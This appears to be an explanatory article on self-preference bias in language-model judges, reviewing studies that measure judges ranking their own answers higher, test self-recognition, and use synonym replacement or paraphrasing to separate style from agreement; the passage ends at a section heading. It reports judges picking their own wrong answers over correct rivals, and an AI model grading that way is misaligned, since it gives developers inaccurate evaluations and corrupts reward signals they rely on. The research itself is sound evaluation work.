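# Style or agreement: why language-model judges favour answers like their own, and how paraphrasing tests it

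## Language-model judges and their preference for their own answers

A language-model judge is a language model that grades answers written by language models. Developers use judges to compare chatbots on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when they train a new model, and to let a model criticise and improve its own drafts. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, but they often have to grade their own answers. Many judges rate those answers higher than other judges do, a tendency usually called self-preference.

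Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (September 2026) measured this preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They put 620 questions from practising US physicians to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the seven other judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own answers by this measure.

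### How a judge compares and scores answers

Language-model judges work in two main formats, described in an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a number. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added (eight models make 28 pairs per question, twenty make 190), while single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers. In either format, the researcher can also give the judge a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, and results like that made language-model judges popular.

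They also found that verdicts depend on which answer comes first. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. This was a hard test, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. But studies of self-preference have to examine near-ties, where a judge's bias towards the first answer can easily be mistaken for a bias towards its own.

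To account for order effects, researchers show the judge every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and combine the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues use a cautious rule that counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and calls everything else a tie. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets a clear verdict stand when the other order produced a tie, and records a tie when two clear verdicts contradict each other. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) instead averages the judge's confidence over the two orders. No rule helps much when the judge is weak. In the latter paper's data, GPT-4 reversed its preference after a swap in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as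 text, found order effects of widely varying size in recent models, along with a tendency to score their own outputs higher.

### Harmful and legitimate self-preference

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. Suppose a judge and another model are asked how many prime numbers lie below 20. The judge answers eight, the other model answers seven, and the judge picks its own answer. Eight is correct, so this is legitimate self-preference. Now suppose the judge had counted 1 as a prime and answered nine, while the other model answered eight. If the judge still picks its own answer, the self-preference is harmful.

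Chen and colleagues built their study on this distinction. They used tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, multiple-choice facts and short programs) and kept the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. Two rates then describe a judge:

Harmful rate = cases where the judge picks its own answer and the rival is right ÷ all cases where the rival is right

Legitimate share = cases where the judge picks its own answer and is right ÷ all cases where the judge picks its own answer

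The legitimate share and the harmful rate have different denominators, so a strong model can score high on both. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a legitimate share of nearly 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. It was seldom wrong, so few of its votes for itself were undeserved, but when it was wrong, it usually voted for its own answer anyway. The reason can't be determined from these rates alone. The model may be repeating its mistake, since a model that miscounts the primes when writing an answer will probably miscount them again when grading.

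An overall average can hide all of this, as a formula in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes plain:

Net bias = (1 − A) × H − A × (1 − L)

Here A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, H is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. If A, H and L are all 0.8, both terms are 0.16 and the net bias is zero, even though the judge picks its own answer four times out of five when that answer is worse.

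### Holding the answer fixed

Clinical questions rarely come with an answer key, so Ansari and colleagues needed another way to separate self-preference from quality. They kept the answer the same and changed the judge. Each judge saw all eight answers at once, without names and in random order, scored them on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them from best to worst with no ties. For each answer the measure is:

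Rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Rank 1 is the top, so a positive number means the judge ranked the answer higher than the other judges did. All the judges rank an excellent answer near the top, which lowers both terms equally, so differences in quality between answers cancel out.

A judge's win rate for its own answers is a poor measure of bias, because those answers may deserve to win. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the outside judges also put its answers near the top, and its rank bias was a fairly ordinary +0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate, 89.5%, but the largest rank bias, +2.94. Calculated from the published figures, its average rank for its own answers was about 1.7, compared with about 4.7 from the other judges. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the panel and beat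 their competitors in only 30% and 19% of their own comparisons, so a study that counted wins would have found no bias in either. Each still ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, by 0.73 and 0.32 positions.

The bias persisted under two changes to the set-up. The five criteria might have rewarded a particular way of writing, so the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions again without any criteria. The average bias was +1.26, almost unchanged, although for the smaller Qwen model it could no longer be distinguished from zero. In the second check, on 200 questions, the judges saw which model had written each answer, and the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 positions, or about 8%. Hiding the models' names therefore does little to protect an evaluation, since the judges are responding to something in the text of the answers.

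Using a fixed answer removes differences between answers, but judges may still have different standards for a good answer. On a given question, the judge that wrote the answer could be the one that is right about the medicine. The physician review that might settle this is unfinished. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the affinity may come from "shared style or preferred kinds of evidence", but they tested neither. The two differ because a preference for one kind of clinical trial over another is partly a view about medicine, while a preference for short paragraphs has nothing to do with whether the treatment works.

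### Judges that mark themselves down

Not every study finds judges leaning the same way. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on 100 general instructions. They had two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of ten, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each judge then compared its own answer with equally good answers from other models, in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if the judge chose it both times.

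The raw rate still needs a baseline. Yang and colleagues gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target in both presentation orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers 74.1% of the time and the target answers 43.4% of the time, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answers 19.3% of the time and the target answers 42.2% of the time, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero.

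Seven of the 20 judges should probably be excluded because they failed a basic test, which required them to pick the better of two answers at least 80% of the time when the gap was at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B did so 51% of the time. Its measured bias is almost exactly zero, but it hardly ever gave the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. The 13 judges that passed are still split, with six favouring their own answers, five disfavouring them and two showing almost no bias.

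The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they test different models and use different measures. In the second, "equal quality" means that two particular language models rated the answers as equal. Human experts agreed with that sorting in a respectable 80% or so of deliberately difficult cases, but a judge whose standards differ from those of the two scoring models can still look biased in either direction. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to subtract a judge's general taste in style, but the target answer in each pair is arbitrary, so the baseline mostly reflects how consistent the judge is when the order changes. If a judge likes numbered lists and its own answers contain more of them than other models' answers do, that taste still shows up as self-preference. The study does establish that language models do not inevitably favour their own answers.

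### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

Soon after language models came into use as judges, Zheng and colleagues examined whether the models favoured their own answers. They called this tendency "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was real. They wrote that a controlled test was difficult because they could not easily reword an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

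Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They tested this on summaries of news articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human writers. Without any special training, GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries much more strongly than their quality could justify, since human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in only 57% of pairs. The main experiment used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. After 500 examples of the recognition task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the training runs, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition.

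To test whether the correlation had a simpler cause, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Self-recognition and self-preference followed the same trend in these models. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis, but the result does not clearly support it. One version of GPT-3.5 that had learned to pick the longer summary identified its own summaries only 17% of the time and preferred them only 19% of the time. It presumably kept picking by length whichever question it got, which would make the two scores move together without any recognition. An experiment with false name labels also gave mixed results. Swapping the labels cut GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32 on one set of articles, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on the other, and had no effect on Llama 2.

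Later work cast doubt on whether models can recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on short texts and 72% on longer ones. When asked to name the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10–11% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and between 94% and 97.7% of their answers named models from the GPT and Claude families. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good prose with those famous names.

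Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how models are tested. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models under several conditions and found that accuracy varied with the kind of task and was higher when a model could compare two texts side by side than when it saw one alone. Models also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better, so a strong model appeared good at recognising itself against weak rivals but did worse than chance against stronger ones. In the side-by-side format, a model's answers to "which is yours?" and "which is better?" were closely correlated. Quality does not fully explain the results, though, because 21 of 23 model configurations still scored above chance in that format against rivals with equal ratings from human voters, 17 of them by a clear margin.

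The training experiment by St. Amand and colleagues is the best evidence so far that recognition can cause preference. After being trained to identify its own text, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked its own answers as much as 0.76 places higher when it served as a judge. When it was instead trained to claim a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher. Greater sensitivity to style in general would not have redirected the preference to the Qwen model. However, the smallest of the three models they trained mostly shifted in the opposite direction, and the experiment tested judges deliberately trained to recognise an author, which ordinary judges are not.

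Recognition would have to depend on features of the text, and St. Amand and colleagues did not identify which ones their models relied on. A judge might favour an answer because it uses wording the judge would have used, or because it makes claims the judge would have made. The judge's own answers contain both, and none of these measurements separates their effects on the ranking.

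## The two explanations and what each predicts

According to the style explanation, a judge favours its own answers because they are written in its style. Style covers whatever can change in a text while its claims stay the same, such as word choice, sentence structure and layout. A judge that prefers its own style would favour an answer written that way even if the answer made a claim the judge would mark as wrong.

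On the agreement account, the judge favours its own answers because they make claims it would make again. Semantic agreement is this match between an answer's claims and those the judge would make. A judge that responds to it would favour the same claim in anyone's wording. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to reduce self-preference by rewording answers, then set out both explanations in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, where they call agreement "shared belief".

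The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A developer can weaken a bias towards style by rewording the answers before the judge reads them. Rewording doesn't reduce a bias towards answers the judge agrees with. Mahbub and Feng think nobody could remove that bias completely, because the judge's verdicts would then have to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. Removing it completely would also be undesirable, since agreement does harm only when the judge's belief is wrong.

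Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less expected by the model. In four of the six open models they tested this way, a text's chance of winning depended on its perplexity in much the same way whether or not the judge had written it. A preference for low perplexity fits the style account, but it also fits the agreement account, because a text can be unexpected for what it claims as well as for how it is worded. For example, if a model's answer to how many primes are below 20 is "eight", then "nine" will be unexpected in almost any wording.

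### One question, four answers

Mahbub and Feng worked mainly with reading comprehension. Each language model read a passage of about 4,200 words, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Answers like these are fairly easy to divide into claim and wording, as a much shorter invented example shows:

*The four o'clock ferry was still at the pier at half past. The rain had stopped an hour earlier, but the captain kept looking up the road to the station. When the doctor came running with her bag, he cast off at once.*

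The question is why the ferry left late. The judge, which writes formally, answered that the weather delayed it. The rival answered more plainly, and correctly, that the captain was waiting for the doctor. Writing each claim in both styles gives four texts.

| | Judge's wording | Rival's wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's claim (wrong)** | The passage indicates that adverse weather delayed the ferry's departure. | The ferry left late because the weather was bad. |
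| **Rival's claim (right)** | The passage indicates that the captain's wait for the doctor delayed the ferry's departure. | The ferry left late because the captain was waiting for the doctor. |

An ordinary evaluation shows the judge only the texts that the two models wrote: the formal weather answer and the plain doctor answer. If the judge picks the weather answer, both explanations fit its choice.

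Other pairings separate the two explanations. When the weather answer appears in both wordings, a judge that responds only to style will pick the formal version, while one that responds only to agreement has no reason to prefer either. When both claims are worded formally, only agreement gives the judge a reason to choose, and it favours the weather answer. The explanations make opposite predictions when the plain weather answer is paired with the formal doctor answer. A judge that responds only to agreement will pick the weather answer, while one that responds only to style will pick the doctor answer, which is correct, but will do so because of its wording.

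### Other causes of the same vote

A judge can also favour its own answer because that answer is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated scores to show why an outside measure of quality is necessary. In the simulation, a judge's score for an answer is 0.8 times the answer's quality, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the judge wrote it. Given two answers of quality 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. The judge's scores alone don't reveal this bonus, because they also reflect how good its answers are. For real answers, the paper uses the average of three people's ratings of each of 5,364 responses as the outside measure.

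Self-recognition is another possible cause, although a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, as Panickssery and colleagues point out. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect ratings of material with no individual writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another language model's, raised its score by 0.43 points on average. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference. An authorship label can therefore change a score even when the wording and content stay the same.

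A judge could recognise its own unlabelled answer by its style or its claims. Chae and colleagues found that a simple classifier, given only the list of chosen sentences, could identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A model's choice of content can therefore identify it without its wording. The judges showed little sign of using this information. They preferred their own unlabelled selections by 0.18 points, after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This preference fell to almost zero without the two judges that gave most selections nearly the same score. This is not strong evidence against the agreement account, because choosing ingredients for a story is a matter of taste and involves no true or false claims.

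Finally, the judge may be guessing. If it can't tell whether the weather or the doctor delayed the ferry, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, giving a harmful rate of about 50% without any preference for its own wording or claims. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* proposes replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and comparing the votes.

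### A simple model of the vote

A short formula can represent both explanations. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge picks its own answer. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, +1 to 73% and −1 to 27%.

Log-odds of choosing own answer = q + b × S + c × C

The terms are:

- q is the quality term, meaning the log-odds for a judge with no preference for its own style or claims. It is negative when the rival's answer is better.
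- S is the style difference. It is 1 if only the judge's answer is in the judge's wording, 0 if the two answers are equally close to that wording, and −1 if only the rival's answer is in it.
- C is the claim difference, scored in the same way for claims the judge would make.
- b and c are the weights the judge gives to style and to agreement.

If style alone explains the preference, b is positive and c is zero, and if agreement alone explains it, the reverse is true. Both can also be positive. A judge that guesses has log-odds near zero whatever the answers contain. Self-recognition has no separate term, so its effect is included in b if the judge recognises its own wording and in c if it recognises its own claims.

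LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) also used an additive formula, to analyse human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. The formula gives every language model a strength and adds terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to language-model judges, with terms for quality, similarity of style, length and whether the judge and the answer came from the same family of models.

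The formula's reliability depends on how style is measured. Awuni and colleagues compared texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning along with some of its style. Two texts that make the same claim in different words can have similar embeddings, and differences in hedging or the use of lists may barely change them. The style term had no detectable effect on the votes, but this is weak evidence against the style account because embeddings may miss such differences. Accounting for a second measure, how predictable each answer was to the judge, reduced the estimated same-family preference by 61%. Like perplexity, though, predictability reflects claims as well as wording.

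Even perfect measures would not separate the accounts in unedited answers. In studies of harmful self-preference, one answer is right and the other wrong, so the two claims always differ. The judge's answer has the judge's wording and the judge's claim, and the rival's has neither. S and C are both 1 in every pair, and the formula reduces to:

Log-odds = q + b + c

Suppose q is known from an outside measure, and the votes then give b + c = 1.5. Style could account for all of this, agreement could, or both could contribute in any proportion, and every split would fit the votes equally well. Collecting another thousand pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate b from c.

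Comparing answers from closely related models doesn't separate the two explanations either, because such models may share both wording and views. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, and the researchers could not say whether models in a family resembled each other in writing style, reasoning or ideas about what makes an answer good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and post-training data as two factors in self-preference. Post-training data is also hard to assign to one explanation, because it can teach a model what to claim as well as how to write.

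### What each edit should do

Editing the answers can change S without changing C. If a paraphrase removes all of the judge's style from its answer, neither answer has that style, so S falls from 1 to 0, C stays at 1, and the log-odds become q + c. If an edit removes only a fraction r of the style, the log-odds are q + (1 − r) × b + c. Replacing two words with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did, should therefore have a smaller effect than a full rewrite.

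In judge paraphrasing, the judge rewords the rival answer, so both answers are in the judge's style and S is again 0. S is also 0 when another model rewrites both answers in one new style. Crossing puts the judge's claim in the rival's wording and the rival's claim in the judge's wording. S becomes −1, and the log-odds of choosing the judge's claim are q − b + c.

The table gives invented numbers for a question the judge gets wrong, with q at −0.5 and b + c at 1.5. The percentages show how often the judge would choose the answer that makes its own claim if editing left quality unchanged. A judge with no preference for its own style or claims would choose that wrong answer 38% of the time.

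| Pair shown to the judge | Log-odds | Style only (b = 1.5, c = 0) | Equal weights (b = c = 0.75) | Agreement only (b = 0, c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited answers | q + b + c | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Judge's answer, half reworded | q + b/2 + c | 56% | 65% | 73% |
| Judge's answer, fully reworded | q + c | 38% | 56% | 73% |
| Rival's answer in the judge's style | q + c | 38% | 56% | 73% |
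| Both answers in one new style | q + c | 38% | 56% | 73% |
| Wording and claims crossed | q − b + c | 12% | 38% | 73% |

A full rewording lowers the log-odds by b and crossing lowers them by 2b, so either edit can reveal the weight of style. Neither edit changes which answer makes the judge's own claim, so neither can separate the effect of agreement, c, from that of quality, q. If the judge still picks the weather after every rewording, it may be agreeing with itself, or the wrong answer may be one that would appeal to any reader. Estimating c therefore requires an outside measure of quality as well as the edits.

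The three complete rewordings should also give the same result. If they don't, either an edit has changed something besides style or the formula is too simple. If b is not negative, none of the edits should make the judge choose its own answer more often. Mahbub and Feng found such an increase after judge paraphrasing and attributed it to shared belief, but a constant c can't produce it. The paraphrase might have made the rival answer worse, which would raise q. Or the judge might give more weight to claims once the wording no longer distinguishes the answers, in which case c depends on S and the effects are not additive.

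### Features that are neither clearly style nor clearly claim

The ferry answers are convenient examples because each makes a single claim. Real answers also give evidence, add detail and express doubt. One way to separate style from claims is to ask whether a reader could consistently accept one text and reject the other. If so, the texts make different claims. By this test, many features that look like habits of writing involve claims.

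Two answers can reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Both might say that the captain was waiting for the doctor, but one might cite the fact that he kept looking up the road, and the other that he cast off as soon as she arrived. A reader could find the first piece of evidence unconvincing and the second decisive. A judge may prefer the answer that uses the evidence it would have picked, and that preference is closer to agreement than to style. Judges also differ in how much they favour content that is unique to one answer, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026).

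Level of detail is harder to deal with because it also changes an answer's length. In the LMSYS analysis, length had a much larger effect on human votes than headings, bold text or lists. LMSYS cautions that a longer answer may also be a better one, for example when it includes the reasoning behind a solution. Among the medical answers that Ansari and colleagues studied, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Length was less consistently linked to self-preference. Judges showed less self-preference on answers that were unusually long for the model that wrote them, but more on unusually long consultations with simulated patients. A paraphrase that shortens an answer could therefore change the vote by changing the answer's length, content or style.

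Hedging is also hard to classify as style or content. "The weather may have delayed the ferry" is a weaker claim than "the weather delayed the ferry", yet some models put "may" in nearly every sentence. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, and then gave its list. GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. A human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4's opening remark is a true claim about what it can do, an interpretation of what the user wanted, and a stock phrase, so the example fits both the agreement and the style explanations.

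The order of an argument is closer to style. An answer can open with its conclusion or build up to it, and a reader who accepts every step in one order should accept them all in the other. But order can suggest which reason matters most, and it can make an error easier to spot. Restructuring code raises a similar problem. Mahbub and Feng had a model restructure programs, kept only the versions whose output matched the original on every test, and treated the restructuring as a change of style. That is reasonable as far as the program's output goes, but a judge checking whether the code is correct may find one structure easier to follow.

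Layout is part of style by definition, but it can also affect quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges with human readers on 30 pairs of texts, each with one version in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version more often than the human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate, so its preference may reflect a real gain in readability. In the formula, that gain belongs in q, and only preference beyond what it justifies belongs in b.

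The value of b depends on what the paraphraser changes. If it drops a "may" or replaces one piece of evidence with another, the experiment counts the effect as style. If it keeps these features, the experiment attributes their effect to the claims. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length, any of which a paraphrase can alter without changing the main claim.

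## Rewording the judge's own answer

If wording helps a judge's own answer win, that answer should win less often once it is reworded. Mahbub and Feng tested this by replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, leaving the rival answer alone and having the judge choose again. The judges then picked their own wrong answers somewhat less often. The researchers think this is because the judges recognised their own text less well, but their figures don't fit that explanation very closely.

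### The reading-comprehension test

Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 validation questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Human annotators supplied the correct answers. Five models answered the questions and then served as judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek.

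The slides *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) show two models' answers to a question about how a ship in the science-fiction story "The Starbusters" could navigate through an alien cosmos. One model answered that the crew calculated the route, "as evidenced by Bayne's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course". The other answered that the crew could sight alien stars, "which corresponds to option B". That phrase also appears in the sample answer that the researchers' prompt gives to every model. Some differences in wording between the models may therefore reflect only how closely each one copied the sample.

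The judge receives the passage, the question and both answers, with an instruction to choose the correct one. A judge that follows this instruction should vote for the claim it considers correct, however it is worded. The test therefore favours votes based on agreement, which makes any effect of wording more notable.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any verdict that changed with the order. They also dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. In the remaining pairs, a judge whose own answer is wrong can pick either the rival answer, which counts as accurate, or its own, which counts as harmful. Its accuracy in these cases is therefore 100% minus its harmful rate.

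Before any editing, the larger models overrated their own answers and the smaller ones underrated theirs. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although it won only 66% according to the answer key. It judged more accurately than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong.

### Claiming an answer and voting for it

In a separate conversation, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65). A judge that claimed the wrong answer as its own usually voted for it too.

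The correlation doesn't establish that recognition came first. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to attribute to themselves whichever text they rate as better, and a judge that does this will produce the same correlation without recognising its own writing. It could rate the wrong answer as correct, and therefore both vote for it and attribute it to itself.

Differences between the judges could also add to the 0.63 correlation, which covers 6,669 comparisons and apparently combines all five judges. For example, one judge might claim its own answer 80% of the time and vote for it 80% of the time, while another does each 20% of the time. With equal numbers of cases, their combined results would give a correlation of 0.36 even if neither judge's votes were related to its claims. This effect probably doesn't account for all of the 0.63, but separate correlations for each judge would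 be more informative.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the edit from methods of detecting machine-written text. As they describe it, a method such as DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how much its perplexity changes for a particular model. A large change suggests that the model wrote the text. They reasoned that a judge's recognition of its own answers might be just as sensitive to small changes.

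The analogy is fairly loose, because a detector compares the original text with the altered one, while the judge gets only one version at a time. The experiment also doesn't measure perplexity, so it can't show whether judges recognise text in a similar way.

To make the edit, the researchers gave the question and the judge's answer to Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges. This model picked two words from the judge's explanation and suggested a synonym for each. In the answer about calculating the route, "evidenced" might become "shown" and "efforts" might become "attempts". The researchers swapped in the new words and left the chosen option and the rest of the explanation unchanged. They then repeated the recognition test and the judging. The researchers themselves could not tell an original from its edited version when they saw the two side by side.

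Llama-3.3-70B was chosen as an outside model to avoid bias against any judge, but it comes from the same family as three of the five judges, so it may sometimes have put in a word that those judges would have used themselves. The rule for choosing words is also not entirely clear. According to the paper, the model had to avoid very common words and words from the question, so that the answer would stay relevant. But the printed prompt contains a confusing double negative, which a model could interpret as a request for words that do appear in the question.

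After the edit, the five judges were consistently more accurate when their own answers were wrong. They also became worse at recognising their own answers, especially the more capable models. The paper's appendix gives exact figures for four other judges, which compared their own answers with those of the original five models.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | Self-recognition | Change in overall accuracy |
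|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% → 33.52% | 8.28% → 7.11% | −0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% → 32.18% | 66.99% → 65.89% | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% → 31.43% | 76.23% → 72.94% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% → 63.94% | 46.17% → 42.84% | +0.05 |

These gains are modest, since Mistral-Small still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. In log-odds, its preference for that answer fell by 0.32, and the other three judges' preferences fell by 0.14 to 0.16. If the edit left quality unchanged, each fall equals r × b, where r is the share of style removed and b is the weight of style. For a fall of 0.15, b would be 1.5 if two words carry a tenth of the style but only 0.3 if they carry half of it, and the experiment doesn't show which share is correct.

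Some of the gain may also come from the way the researchers counted verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 consistent verdicts before the edit, 73 for its own wrong answer and 27 for the rival. The edit then makes 20 of the 73 depend on the order of the answers. If the researchers drop those 20, as they did with other order-dependent verdicts, the judge's accuracy rises from 27% to 34% even though no verdict has moved to the rival. That is about the size of Mistral-Small's gain. The edit would still have made the judge less sure of its own answer, but this is a weaker effect than the percentages suggest.

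### What happens when the judge is right

An edit that makes judges vote against their own answers is useful only if they still choose those answers when they are right. Mahbub and Feng therefore made the same edits to answers that were right when the rival's were wrong, and calculated each judge's accuracy over both kinds of case. Accuracy improved for six of the nine judges, with changes ranging from −2.80 for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers concluded that synonym replacement preserves legitimate self-preference. By contrast, steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity while it judges, had by their account reversed about half of the correct decisions in earlier work.

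Their figures make this conclusion doubtful for some judges. Mistral-Small gained almost seven points when its own answer was wrong, yet its overall accuracy fell slightly, so it almost certainly became less accurate when its own answer was right. If the two kinds of case were equally common, that loss would be about seven points.

The style explanation predicts a loss like this. A judge that favours its own wording is more likely to choose its own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Rewording the answer removes part of this advantage, so the judge chooses it less often in both cases. A strong judge can lose more accuracy this way because its own answer is right more often. DeepSeek-V3's answer was the correct one in about two-thirds of its comparisons with the other models, and its overall accuracy fell the most.

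### Did the new words make the answers worse?

A poor synonym could also lose an answer votes by making it clumsy or less precise. "Attempts", for example, suggests failure slightly more than "efforts". To check for this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, before and after editing, to third-party judges. If the new words had made the answers worse, these judges should also have chosen them less often. For every judge, editing its own answer changed its choices much more than editing an answer it hadn't written.

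This is good evidence against a large loss of quality, but the comparison is not entirely even. The self-evaluations are all cases where the judge got the question wrong, whereas a third-party judge may have got it right. A judge that is sure of the answer won't change its vote because of a slightly awkward word. A fall of 0.3 in log-odds moves a judge from 50% to 43%, but moves one that starts at 90% only to 87%. Some of the extra sensitivity could therefore come from uncertainty about hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* examines this problem by re-analysing three of the five judges on QuALITY.

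The researchers also used o3, an OpenAI model, as a stand-in for human readers, and it found little difference in quality between the original and edited answers. They then hired 30 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to compare the two versions. Five people judged each of 500 pairs without knowing which answer had been edited. A binomial test, which checks whether votes split more unevenly than chance would explain, showed no difference.

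Failing to find a difference between the two versions does not show that they are equally good. Even if the votes had split exactly in half, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, assuming 2,500 independent judgments. But five people judging the same pair will often respond to the same features. If they always agreed, the study would in effect have only 500 judgments and a margin of about four points.

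A preference of four percentage points above an even split would matter here, because if people preferred the original 54% of the time, the log-odds would be 0.16, about as large as the shift in three of the four added judges. This comparison is rough, since people and language models may not weigh quality in the same way. To demonstrate equivalence, the researchers would still have had to decide beforehand on the largest difference they could ignore, then show that the whole margin of error fell inside that limit. They report only the result of the ordinary test.

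Mahbub and Feng also used the third-party judges to compare other ways of hiding authorship. They tried replacing four words, adding spelling mistakes, and using TAROT, an existing method for disguising who wrote a text. Feng's slides conclude that "Not all obfuscation methods are helpful". They argue that the best method changes a judge's votes on its own answers a lot and a third party's votes very little, and they express this as a ratio. The ratio penalises edits that simply damage the text, but it can be high for an edit that barely changes either judge's votes. If the judge's votes shift by 2 points and the third party's by half a point, the ratio is 4. If they shift by 12 and 6 points, the ratio is only 2, even though the difference between the shifts is four times as large.

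### Restyled programs

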